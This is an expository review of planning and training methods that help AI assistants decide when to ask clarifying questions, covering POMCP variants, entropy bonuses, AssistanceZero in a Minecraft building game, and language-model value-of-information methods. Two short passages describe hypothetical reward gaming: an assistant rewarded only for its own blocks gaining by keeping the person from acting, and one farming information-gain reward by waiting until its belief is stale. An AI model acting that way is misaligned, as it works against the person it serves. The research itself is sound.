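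In the mug problem, the branch for 0.1372 now receives particles with both goals. If the reading is equally likely under either goal, all weights are equal and the branch settles at about 60% A and 40% B. Fetching A from there is worth 2, so the search finds that the assistant still has to ask after waiting. If the reading were three times as likely under goal B, six A particles with weight 1 and four B particles with weight 3 would give B a probability of 12/18, or 0.67, as Bayes' rule requires.

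POMCPOW needs a formula for how likely each reply is, while plain POMCP needs only a simulator. An assistant normally already has this formula, because it uses its model of the person to update its belief. A second method, PFT-DPW, carries a set of particles through each simulated step, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that 20 particles were enough in their problems.

Each planner had one second per decision, and its rewards were averaged over 1,000 runs. In Light Dark, an agent has to stop at a particular point on a line, but can locate itself accurately only by first going somewhere else. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can use active sonar to find its target, but this alerts the target and makes a hit less likely. In the driving task, a car has to change lanes among drivers whose habits it does not know.

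| Planner | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |
| POMCP with progressive widening | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | not reported |
| POMCP with replies sorted into bins | 61.1 | 28.0 | not reported |

In the first two tasks, POMCP with widening and DESPOT scored almost the same as QMDP, although both are search methods. The hidden states in those tasks are discrete, like the person's possible goals, which supports extending the result beyond the theorem's conditions. In the lane-changing task, the car learns about the other drivers just by watching them, and DESPOT did best.

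POMCPOW still starts every new branch with one particle, so its early estimates lean towards the QMDP scores until more particles arrive. *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (2025) notes that this makes the first rollout from each branch less meaningful, though POMCPOW consistently beat PFT-DPW in the paper's tests. Sunberg and Kochenderfer did not prove that either method converges. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) extends POMCPOW with a different way of choosing which continuous actions to add to the tree. It also presents a sparse-sampling solver as the first known to have global convergence guarantees for POMDPs with continuous spaces.

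### Joysticks and free text

Someone steering a robot arm, like the drivers in the lane-changing task, shows their intentions all the time, so the collapse may do little damage to the robot's motion. But it matters if the builder chose tree search to help the robot decide when to ask. With continuous joystick input, unweighted particles and progressive widening, the planner does far more computation than the QMDP rule but assigns no more value to questions.

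The simplest repair is to sort the input into bins, so that simulations with both goals can share a branch. Two joystick axes with five bins each give 25 possible replies, but six axes give 15,625. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that some bin sizes worked well in Light Dark, where each observation is a single number, but that none helped in Sub Hunt, where each observation has eight numbers.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer do not discuss language, but free text probably causes a similar problem. Their theorem doesn't apply because the number of possible sentences is finite, but a simulated person may rarely use the same wording twice. If each answer has a million equally likely wordings, the chance that 1,000 simulated answers contain a repeat is about 39%. Almost every branch then has one particle, so the search treats the reply on that branch as if it revealed the goal.

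The assistant would then ask too much, or ask the wrong thing. Silence is the same reply every time, so simulations with both goals share its branch and the search values waiting correctly. But any question that gets a worded reply scores 10 minus its penalty, whatever the question is about. If "which mug?" carries a penalty of 1 and "is it cold in here?" a penalty of 0.5, the assistant asks about the temperature. The answer doesn't change its belief about the goal, so it asks again.

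A builder can prevent this by grouping replies by meaning before the search creates branches, for example into "names A", "names B" and "anything else". Alternatively, the planner can weight each particle by the probability of the reply under that particle's goal. CLIPS already uses a language model to estimate such probabilities for its belief update, but a planner would need them at every simulated reply, which could be slow.

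### Running out of particles

POMCP can also start a turn with too few particles, which makes its belief look more certain than it should. In the simplest version, the next turn's belief consists of the particles that reached the branch for the real action and reply. If 10,000 simulations spread evenly over 10 actions and 20 replies, each branch gets 50 particles, and each branch one step further down gets a quarter of a particle on average. If there are 1,024 possible goals, 50 particles can represent at most 5% of them.

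A planner with too few particles undervalues questions because its particles may all have the same goal, which leaves nothing for an answer to settle. In the mug problem at a belief of 0.9, asking is worth 9 and fetching A is worth 8. With five particles, there is a 59% chance that all of them have goal A. In that case, the planner values fetching A at 10 and fetches it. With 20 particles, the chance is still 12%.

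Silver and Veness add altered copies of particles, but these can restore a missing goal only by chance. Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran a separate particle filter for the belief in all their experiments. An assistant with a short list of goals can use the exact belief instead.

### More goals, more actions

POMCP can handle very large numbers of states, but each extra action widens the tree at every node. *POrTAL* (2025), which builds a robot planner partly on POMCP, reports that POMCP needs a lot of effort to narrow its search in unexplored parts of the tree, and more as the number of actions grows. Each question the assistant can ask is another action. An assistant that can fetch any of 30 objects, ask a yes-or-no question about each, or wait has 61 actions, and POMCP has to try all of them at a node before UCB1 starts choosing between them.

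The growth is much worse in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the person also plans around the assistant. The standard conversion to a POMDP makes the planner choose the assistant's action together with a rule for what the person would do under each possible goal. This gives |A_R| · |A_H|^|Θ| combined actions, where A_R is the assistant's set of actions, A_H is the person's, and Θ is the set of goals. If both can add one of four ingredients or nothing, and there are four recipes, there are 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 combined actions.

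In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) show that the planner doesn't have to choose rules for how the person acts. The person knows the goal, so once the planner fixes the assistant's plan, it can work out what the person would do. The planner then chooses among only 5 actions. Their version of POMCP models the simulated person as Lee and colleagues' TICC-MCP later did, with a value at each node for each pair of goal and human action.

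Malik and colleagues tested the adapted planner on a cooking task in which the reward is 1 for the right recipe and 0 otherwise. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.631, compared with 0.429 for standard POMCP and 0.511 for FV-POMCP, a search method for teams whose members see each other's actions. The spreads were wide (±0.221 for the adapted planner), so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The results with two recipes and six or seven ingredients are stronger evidence, because only the adapted planner solved the task within 30,000 simulations.

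In a version of RockSample where the rover could take more than one step per turn, the two competing planners used up 16 gigabytes of memory almost immediately. The adapted planner took less than two hours to solve a case where each party had two steps per turn. The same adaptation sped up an exact solver even more, cutting its time on a problem with three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

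Even with these changes, the planner can still neglect a good action because its first estimate was bad. It still uses random rollouts, and its convergence theorem also concerns only the limit. If the person and the robot each get two turns and pick at random among three ingredients and doing nothing, they make the tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) in 12 cases out of 256, so most rollouts return 0 whatever the first action was. The planner also needs data for every goal to estimate the simulated person's values. With 30,000 simulations, it gets about 7,500 per recipe if there are four recipes, but would get about 30 per recipe if there were a thousand.

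In Malik and colleagues' solutions, the assistant asks no questions because the person teaches it through their actions. Someone who wants soup starts with tomatoes, which no sandwich needs. Someone who wants a sandwich does nothing on their first turn, which is useful only as a signal. When simulated people taught this way, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if the person sometimes chose badly. When the simulated people acted as if they were alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time with a perfectly rational person and about 40% with an error-prone one. The evidence that real people teach like this comes from a pilot study that Malik and colleagues call very preliminary.

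### Rollouts that use the answer

The simplest way to stop the search from undervaluing a question is to use rollouts that act sensibly on the reply. If rollouts in the mug problem fetch the mug that the person last named, asking scores 9 on its first try, or 6 on average if answers are right 85% of the time. Both beat the 2 for fetching A at once, so these estimates would not lead the search to abandon the question, whatever the exploration constant.

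The builder has to write that policy, which is easy for a question like "which mug?" and harder for open questions. A more general version tracks the belief during the rollout and takes the action with the best immediate result under that belief. With 30 goals, this adds about 30 multiplications per simulated step. Using the QMDP rule as the rollout policy is riskier. After an answer that is right 85% of the time, the belief in A is 0.89. The rule waits whenever the belief is below 0.975, so the rollout would wait until it ran out of steps.

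Rollouts that look at the hidden state are popular because they score well on many benchmarks. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's POMCP scored much better on a tagging game than an earlier published result, which they attribute to a rollout policy based on the hidden state. On the same game, the QMDP rule scored −10.5 and POMCPOW −10.3, so a planner had little to gain from seeking information. When asking questions matters, these rollouts reintroduce the QMDP error at the leaves of the tree.

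### An entropy term in the search

Pokharel's remedy leaves the rollouts alone and adds a third term to UCB1:

V(ha) + c · √( ln N(h) / N(ha) ) + e · ΔH / √( ln N(ha) )

Here ΔH is the largest drop in entropy that the search has found anywhere below action a, and e is a constant. The term steers the search towards actions that lead to certainty, even before any simulation has shown that certainty leads to higher reward. It shrinks as the search visits the action more often. Updating the entropy takes a fixed amount of work per particle, so the search runs nearly as fast as it does without the term.

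Pokharel tuned both planners and ran each 100 times on every version of the hallway. The longer version adds distance before and after the clue.

| | POMCP | With entropy term | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hallway, total reward | 4.9 | 82.4 | 88 |
| Short hallway, discounted reward | 2.0 | 28.4 | 44.8 |
| Starting one step from the clue, total | −36.0 | 89.9 | not reported |
| Starting one step from the clue, discounted | −26.0 | 55.2 | not reported |
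| Longer hallway, total | 12.6 | 52.7 | 86 |
| Longer hallway, discounted | 5.5 | −0.1 | 38.5 |

A run ends with +100 or −100, so the average of 100 blind guesses has a standard error of about 10. The differences between POMCP's own scores are therefore partly luck, but the gain in total reward is far too large to be luck. In the longer hallway, the planner with the entropy term reached the star 95% of the time, compared with 62% for POMCP.

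Its discounted reward there was still worse than POMCP's. A 95% success rate should give a total of about 90 before step penalties, so the actual total of 52.7 means the planner took roughly 37 steps on average, when 14 would have been enough. Pokharel suggests that the search may settle on a long route to the clue because the entropy term rewards it as much as a short one. In the mug problem, waiting and then asking would get the same bonus as asking at once.

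The size of the bonus adds to this. The tuned value of e was 500, and learning which hallway it is removes about 0.69 units of entropy. The bonus is still about 130 after 1,000 visits and 93 after a million, while the star is worth 100. The bonus vanishes in theory, but with any realistic search budget it is large enough to distort the choice between actions. Pokharel proposes discounting later drops in entropy, and also testing other tasks, since the evidence comes from one hallway task with perfect observations.

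### Searching on the value of information

Removing uncertainty has no value in itself. For example, asking which mug the person wants removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and asking which of eight dinners they plan to cook tomorrow removes 3. An entropy term gives the dinner question a higher score even if the assistant will not be in the kitchen then.

*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) criticizes Pokharel's method on these grounds and tests a related method, I-UCB POMCP, which adds an entropy term based on observations. I-UCB POMCP was the worst planner on all three benchmarks, which had large observation spaces and were run with budgets of 100 to 1,000 simulations. On two of them it did worse than a planner that ignored observations. Compared with Pokharel's results, this suggests that an entropy term helps when the planner is uncertain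 only about what matters, as in the hallway.

The paper's own planner, VOIMCP, gives every action two copies. In one, the simulated assistant uses the reply, and the tree branches on it. In the other, the assistant ignores the reply, so the tree continues along a single branch and can go deeper. The search reduces the score of the first copy by a fraction κ before comparing the two, so it chooses to branch only where using the reply improves the result by more than that fraction. VOIMCP outperformed every planner it was compared with on all three benchmarks.

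The method is meant to save effort where replies matter little, not to make sure that an assistant asks. A fixed κ can even bring back the endless waiting. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the planner looks three steps ahead in the mug problem. Asking is worth 9, which the deduction lowers to 8.1. Waiting one turn and then asking is worth 8.5, with no deduction because the first step does not use the reply. The planner therefore waits, and it waits again on the next turn if it still looks three steps ahead. If it looked four steps ahead, it would ask.

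Laouar and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from κ, but it is loose. With κ at 0.1, a discount of 0.95 and 20 steps, the limit is about 26 times the largest single reward, although no policy can earn more than about 13 times that reward. They also prove that the loss disappears in the long run if κ shrinks as the search proceeds. They warn that VOIMCP may keep ignoring replies it should use when information is valuable but the search estimates that value poorly.

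### Paying the assistant for information

A bonus inside the search affects only which actions the planner simulates. A builder can also add a term for information to the reward, which changes what the assistant is trying to do, however long it searches. The form of this term matters, because an information-gain term rewards the drop in uncertainty after an observation, while a negative-entropy term penalizes the uncertainty that remains.

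*Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) compares negative-entropy reward with information gain, using a robot that has to determine its own position. Moving fast makes the position much less certain, while moving slowly adds less uncertainty. The robot's sensor then provides the same number of bits in both cases. The negative-entropy reward correctly favors moving slowly. Lauri and colleagues state that information gain favors moving fast, but by their own definition the gain is the same at both speeds.

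A small change produces the wrong choice they describe. Suppose the sensor has an error variance of 1, and the robot's position has a variance of 15 after the fast move and 3 after the slow one. If all errors are normally distributed, the sensor provides 2 bits of information after the fast move and 1 bit after the slow one. The robot gets a larger reward for moving fast because it is rewarded for removing uncertainty that the move itself added. But it ends up less certain of its position, with a variance of 0.94 compared with 0.75 after the slow move.

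If the person can change goals, as in the ghost-hunting game, an assistant rewarded for information gain could earn that reward again and again by waiting until its belief about the goal is out of date and then asking. An assistant is mostly safe from this when the person keeps one goal throughout, because its own actions can't make the goal less certain. In that case, information-gain and negative-entropy rewards rank the possible next actions identically and differ only over time. Without discounting, the information gains over a whole task add up to the total drop in entropy, so an assistant in the mug problem earns the same 0.97 bits whether it asks now or ten turns later. A negative-entropy reward instead penalizes it for every turn it remains unsure.

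Lauri and colleagues add a weighted penalty for remaining uncertainty to the ordinary reward, and the user sets the weight. As with the bonus added to the QMDP rule, no single weight makes the assistant ask exactly when asking is worthwhile. This combined reward also depends on the whole belief, which a POMCP simulation doesn't have because it follows one sampled state. PFT-DPW can use the reward directly, but it must update a set of particles at every simulated step.

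## Learned search when there are very many goals

The planners described so far need either a list of the possible goals or a set of particles to represent the belief. Neither is practical when the person is building a house one block at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants on a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so even a billion particles would almost certainly leave out the one the person wants.

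AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the goal from everything that has happened so far. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining tree search with a trained network. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules of the game, but an assistant cannot do the same for its actions because the person's next action and the reward both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts the person's next action and the reward.

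### The building game

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. At each step, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives the assistant more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. Placing or breaking a block gives both of them a reward of 1 if it brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it further away.

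The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked. The designer therefore supplies examples of goals instead of a complete list. Laidlaw and colleagues tested only on houses they had kept out of training.

### One network, four predictions

The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from step to step, so its outputs depend on the whole history h. It has four:

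| Output | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Policy | Which action the assistant should take |
| Value | The total discounted reward from here on |
| Goal | The block type at each position in the finished house |
| Person's action | What the person will do next |

The goal output gives a probability for each block type at each position, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These probabilities are enough to score placing or breaking a block, because the reward for either depends on only one position. But they do not record how positions are related. If a wall is either all stone or all wood, each with probability 0.5, the output is the same as if each block were independently stone or wood with equal probability. The network has to recover the relation from the history. For example, once the person places one stone block, the network can predict stone for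 the rest of the wall.

Training alternates between playing and learning. The assistant plays 256 games in parallel with a simulated person, and the network then learns from the recorded steps, for 500 rounds and about 8 million steps in all. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the average over recorded steps of

KL(search ‖ policy) + 0.01 · (value − return)² − 3 · log P(true goal | h) + λ · KL(goal prediction now ‖ goal prediction then) − log P(person's actual action | h)

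where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The terms work as follows:

1. The policy term moves the policy toward the actions that the search chose most often.
2. The value term compares the predicted value with the discounted reward that the pair went on to earn.
3. The goal term penalizes a low probability for the true house, which the training program knows. A position contributes 0.51 if its true block type had probability 0.6, and 0.11 if it had 0.9. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies, so training pushes the output toward the belief that Bayes' rule would give.
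4. The fourth term discourages the goal prediction from moving far from the one the network made when the step was recorded. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Its weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training.
5. The last term trains the prediction of the person's next action.

In a small test, removing the fourth term cut the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to 18%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. Removing the memory cut the share to zero, although the network's input still included every block and who had last changed each position.

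### How the search uses them

Each simulation runs down the tree and back as in POMCP, but it uses the network in four places:

1. Choose the assistant's action with the highest Q + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average result of the action so far, P(a) is its probability under the policy output, N is the number of simulations that have chosen an action at this node, and n is how many of them chose this one.
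2. Sample the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. Estimate the reward of the two actions from the goal prediction.
4. At a new history, run the network and use its value output in place of a rollout.

POMCP has to try every action at a node once, which would be impossible with thousands of actions and the 100 simulations per decision that AssistanceZero uses in training. AssistanceZero instead uses its policy output to direct simulations toward plausible actions. Its search also picks the type of action first and the position second.

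Unlike POMCP, which samples one goal for each simulation and keeps it, AssistanceZero does not sample a goal. Its simulated person still behaves consistently because each predicted action depends on the simulated actions before it. For example, a person who has started building a stone wall in the simulation will probably keep using stone.

### Which goal prediction scores the rewards

To give credit for learning, the search has to score later rewards with the goal prediction that the assistant would have by then.

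Suppose the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to a wall having one more row of eight blocks. Placing one of them now has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and placing all eight has 1.6. If the person's next action will show whether the row exists, the assistant can watch first and then place eight blocks or none, for an expected 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 (ignoring the discount and the person's own blocks). A search that scored every step with the present prediction would still value each block at 0.2 after that action, so it would find no benefit in watching. In the two-mug problem, such a search would value asking at −1 + 2 = 1 and fetching mug A at 2, so it would never ask. The QMDP rule makes the opposite error by scoring later actions as if the goal were known.

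AssistanceZero uses the updated prediction. According to the appendix, the basic version scores both players' actions with the prediction at h′, the history after the imagined reply. In games like this one, where the reward splits into a part for each player, the search uses

reward = Σ R_person(s, a; θ) · P(θ | h′) + Σ R_assistant(s, a; θ) · P(θ | h)

where θ is the goal and h is the history at the tree node where the two act. The appendix refers to P(θ | h) as the prediction at the current timestep, but this means the current step of the simulation. That prediction already includes every reply imagined earlier on the path, and leaves out only the reply that comes at the same moment as the assistant's action. So two steps into a simulation, the search scores the assistant's blocks with what the first imagined reply revealed.

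The search treats the two parts differently to reduce noise. The assistant picks its action without knowing the goal, so its expected reward is the same whichever prediction the search uses. In the wall example, the expected reward is 0.2 before the reply. Afterwards it is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, which also averages 0.2. Using the earlier prediction removes this variation. It would be wrong to use the earlier prediction for the person's actions, because they depend on the goal. If the person places a block in the uncertain row, that is evidence that the row exists, so the placement is worth close to 1.

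The two versions agree only if the predictions after each possible reply, weighted by how likely each reply is, average to the prediction before the reply. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but a network that learns its outputs separately satisfies it only approximately. If the goal output grew more confident after every possible reply, the search would give credit for learning that had not happened.

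### What the value output adds

The search tree is small because each simulation adds one node, and the assistant uses 100 simulations per decision in training and only 20 in tests. The person has so many possible actions that the search may visit a given imagined reply just once. It then cannot work out the best response to that reply, and its estimate depends on the value output at the new node.

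The value output can supply the missing credit. It learns from the rewards the pair earned after similar histories, so it should be higher after a revealing reply if the assistant usually did better from there. In the mug problem, an accurate value output would serve the same purpose as a rollout that acts on the person's answer. When replies never repeat, some versions of POMCP behave like the QMDP rule because each new branch appears to settle the goal. AssistanceZero avoids this failure because every node has a full goal prediction, however few simulations reach it.

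However, the value output is learned from the assistant's own past behavior. If the assistant never asked questions in training, the output would not have been trained on what follows an answer, and if it asked but ignored the answers, the output would rate them as worthless. Random noise in the search's choices makes the assistant try some unlikely actions, but this may not be enough for it to learn the value of a question when using the answer takes several well-chosen steps.

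The discount factor is another limit. At 0.95 per step, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 8% of its undiscounted value, and one 100 steps away for 0.6%. A game can last 1,500 steps, so neither the search nor the value output will put much weight on information that becomes useful only late in the game.

### Results with simulated people

The main baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the assistant's behavior directly from the rewards, without planning. The table gives averages over 1,000 games in unseen houses, with a simulated person who imitates recorded players.

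| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search off in tests | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because its reward signal is very noisy. The reward includes the person's actions, and even a sensible guess about the goal often loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing blocks tends to lose reward, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that an assistant trained this way could gain by keeping the person from acting. Training PPO to predict the goal as a side task did not help, which suggests that the prediction is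 useful mainly when a planner uses it.

Turning the search off in tests made no difference. By then the policy output had learned to choose much as the search would, so a deployed assistant could run the network once per step without searching. Search may still have been necessary during training, when the policy learned its choices.

The experiments also leave out a planner that uses the same goal prediction but ignores the value of information, such as one that always takes the action with the highest immediate expected reward. So it is unclear how much of the 27% came from looking ahead and how much from predicting houses well.

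### Choosing the simulated person

AssistanceZero needs a human model to play against, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Some maximize reward, some imitate 18 recorded games by five people, and some use a method called piKL, which runs a tree search starting from the imitation model's choices. In the table, a lower prediction error means the model gave higher probability to what real people did when they built alone.

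| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that maximize reward build too fast and predict people badly. The imitation models predict people well, but their small errors accumulate and they build too slowly. The piKL models come close to real people on both measures.

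Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall. POMCoP was also sensitive to its human model, but in AssistanceZero, errors in the model affect everything the network learns, including its goal predictions.

With the piKL model trained on all the recordings, the simulated person needed 179 actions with help and 245 alone. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation, one to predict the person's next action and another to copy an expert human helper. Both built less than 3% of the house, even though the one that copied the expert was the best of 540 training configurations.

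### Sixteen players

In the study with real players, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that copied an expert, and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between players. The players did not know which assistant they had.

Players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). The study is small, and each player had already built the house at least once. They may have been quicker and more decisive than someone starting a new project, which would make their goals easier to infer.

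Videos on the project page by Laidlaw and colleagues show the assistant helping. In one, the assistant watches the person outline a foundation, then helps dig it out. In another, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant breaks the rest.

The game has no action for asking a question, and nobody exchanged messages in the recordings that trained the human models. The results therefore show that the method can learn from watching and from corrections, but they are not evidence about asking. Placing a wrong block lowers the reward by 1, but removing it earns 1 back, so a bad guess loses little more than the time it takes to undo. An assistant in this game can therefore find out what the person wants by building something and seeing whether the person leaves it in place. This method would work poorly for actions that are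 hard to undo, such as sending an email or cutting wood.

### Language models that calculate whether to ask

Typed requests also have too many possible goals to list. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat assistants, discourages questions because it rewards highly rated single responses, and the benefit of a question comes a turn later. They sketch a version of their game in which the actions are messages, but leave building it to future work.

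Other researchers calculate the value of a question while the conversation is going on. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, prompt a language model for a probability distribution over the things the person might want. For each candidate question, the model predicts how likely each answer would be and how the distribution would change. The agent asks the question with the highest

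Σ P(answer) · V(belief after the answer) − V(belief now) − c

provided that the result is positive. V is the expected reward of the best final action under a belief, and c is the penalty for asking. To keep the sum short, the agent may only ask questions with a fixed set of answers.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each condition. On a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when the penalty per question was 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, asking only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty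 could not have done worse on average than acting at once. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated what its questions would achieve. Dong and colleagues also found its probabilities less reliable for diagnosis.

The rule values each question as if the agent will act right after the answer, so it undervalues questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose that 100 animals are equally likely, a correct guess earns a reward of 1, and each question reduces the reward by 0.05. Any yes-or-no question raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, however evenly it divides the animals. That gain of 0.01 is less than 0.05, so an agent following the rule guesses immediately. But seven questions are enough to identify the animal, for a total of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

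*Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes a way to look further ahead. A language model writes several yes-or-no questions about the remaining possibilities and sorts the possibilities by answer. The search then explores sequences of these questions. Limiting answers to yes or no also avoids the problem of free-text replies that never repeat.

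### Allowing for corrections

People often correct an assistant without being asked, which can make a question unnecessary. Suppose the person in the mug problem will send back a wrong mug, and the detour loses 2 points. Fetching mug A is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than the 9 for asking. If the detour loses more than 2.5 points, asking is better.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that makes this comparison using a handful of hypotheses about what the person wants. A language model proposes the hypotheses and weights them by how well they fit the conversation, which avoids CLIPS's need to go through every possible goal. If none of the hypotheses is right, the method estimates a question's value from the wrong possibilities.

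REVOIR simulates an answer to each candidate question, reweights the hypotheses and scores the best action that would follow. If the person can make corrections, it also simulates a correction and a second attempt. It never plans a second question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe its estimate as myopic. Computation is one reason not to plan further. With five hypotheses and five questions, simulating every pair takes 25 answers, and repeating this after each answer would take another 625.

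The first test used 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the person. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR gave more correct answers than methods that only prompt a model to reason before it acts. A version that maximized information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. A version that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold also asked more. With GPT-5.4-mini, these two versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the person could correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method to need fewer questions and corrections in total. Giving the ordinary reasoning models more time to think made them ask fewer questions.

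In the second test, an agent prepared meals in a simulated household for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had no examples of, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. The score did not penalize questions, so asking fewer cannot explain that advantage. Some of it probably comes from how REVOIR tracks preferences or from the example people in its prompt. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it began cooking. Neither test involved real users.

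### Training over whole conversations

Training can credit a question for what happens many turns later, without any search during the conversation. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started with a very detailed description of an image, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes the final description. Its reward is the share of the removed details it recovers, so two out of three earns 0.67.

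The paper defines the value of a question as the gain from asking it and then acting, the same one-step measure that Dong and colleagues use. Its training looks beyond one step, because the reward arrives at the end of the conversation and covers every question in it. Some of the simulated users stop answering at a point the assistant can't predict, which gives it a reason to ask the most important question first. If two answers are worth 0.6 and 0.2, and half of all users stop after one, asking the more valuable question first earns 0.7 on average, while the reverse order earns 0.5.

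M R and colleagues tested the result in a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. People matched a reference image significantly better with the trained assistant than with the untrained model, with fewer questions and in less time. This is the most direct evidence here that training can teach an assistant to ask well. It comes from a task where every missing detail has a definite answer and the final image is easy to compare with the one the person wanted.

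Other designs spread the reward over the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant on the average of the simulated user's ratings at each turn. This counts later turns, but it can still discourage questions. A question rated 2 followed by a perfect answer rated 5 averages 3.5, which is lower than the average for two mediocre answers rated 4 each.

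The choice of simulated user matters as much here as it did in Minecraft. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small model with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a language model playing a user over the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages over the untrained one 58% of the time. A larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned one did. The study measured overall preference and did not separately assess when the assistants asked questions.

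Training with vaguer simulated users has had mixed results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a method that rewrites precise requests as vague ones, and reports that the agent learned to ask only when necessary. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained tool-using agents with simulated users who left out information that the reward depended on. None of its training schedules produced agents that served such users better than agents trained with users who volunteered it.
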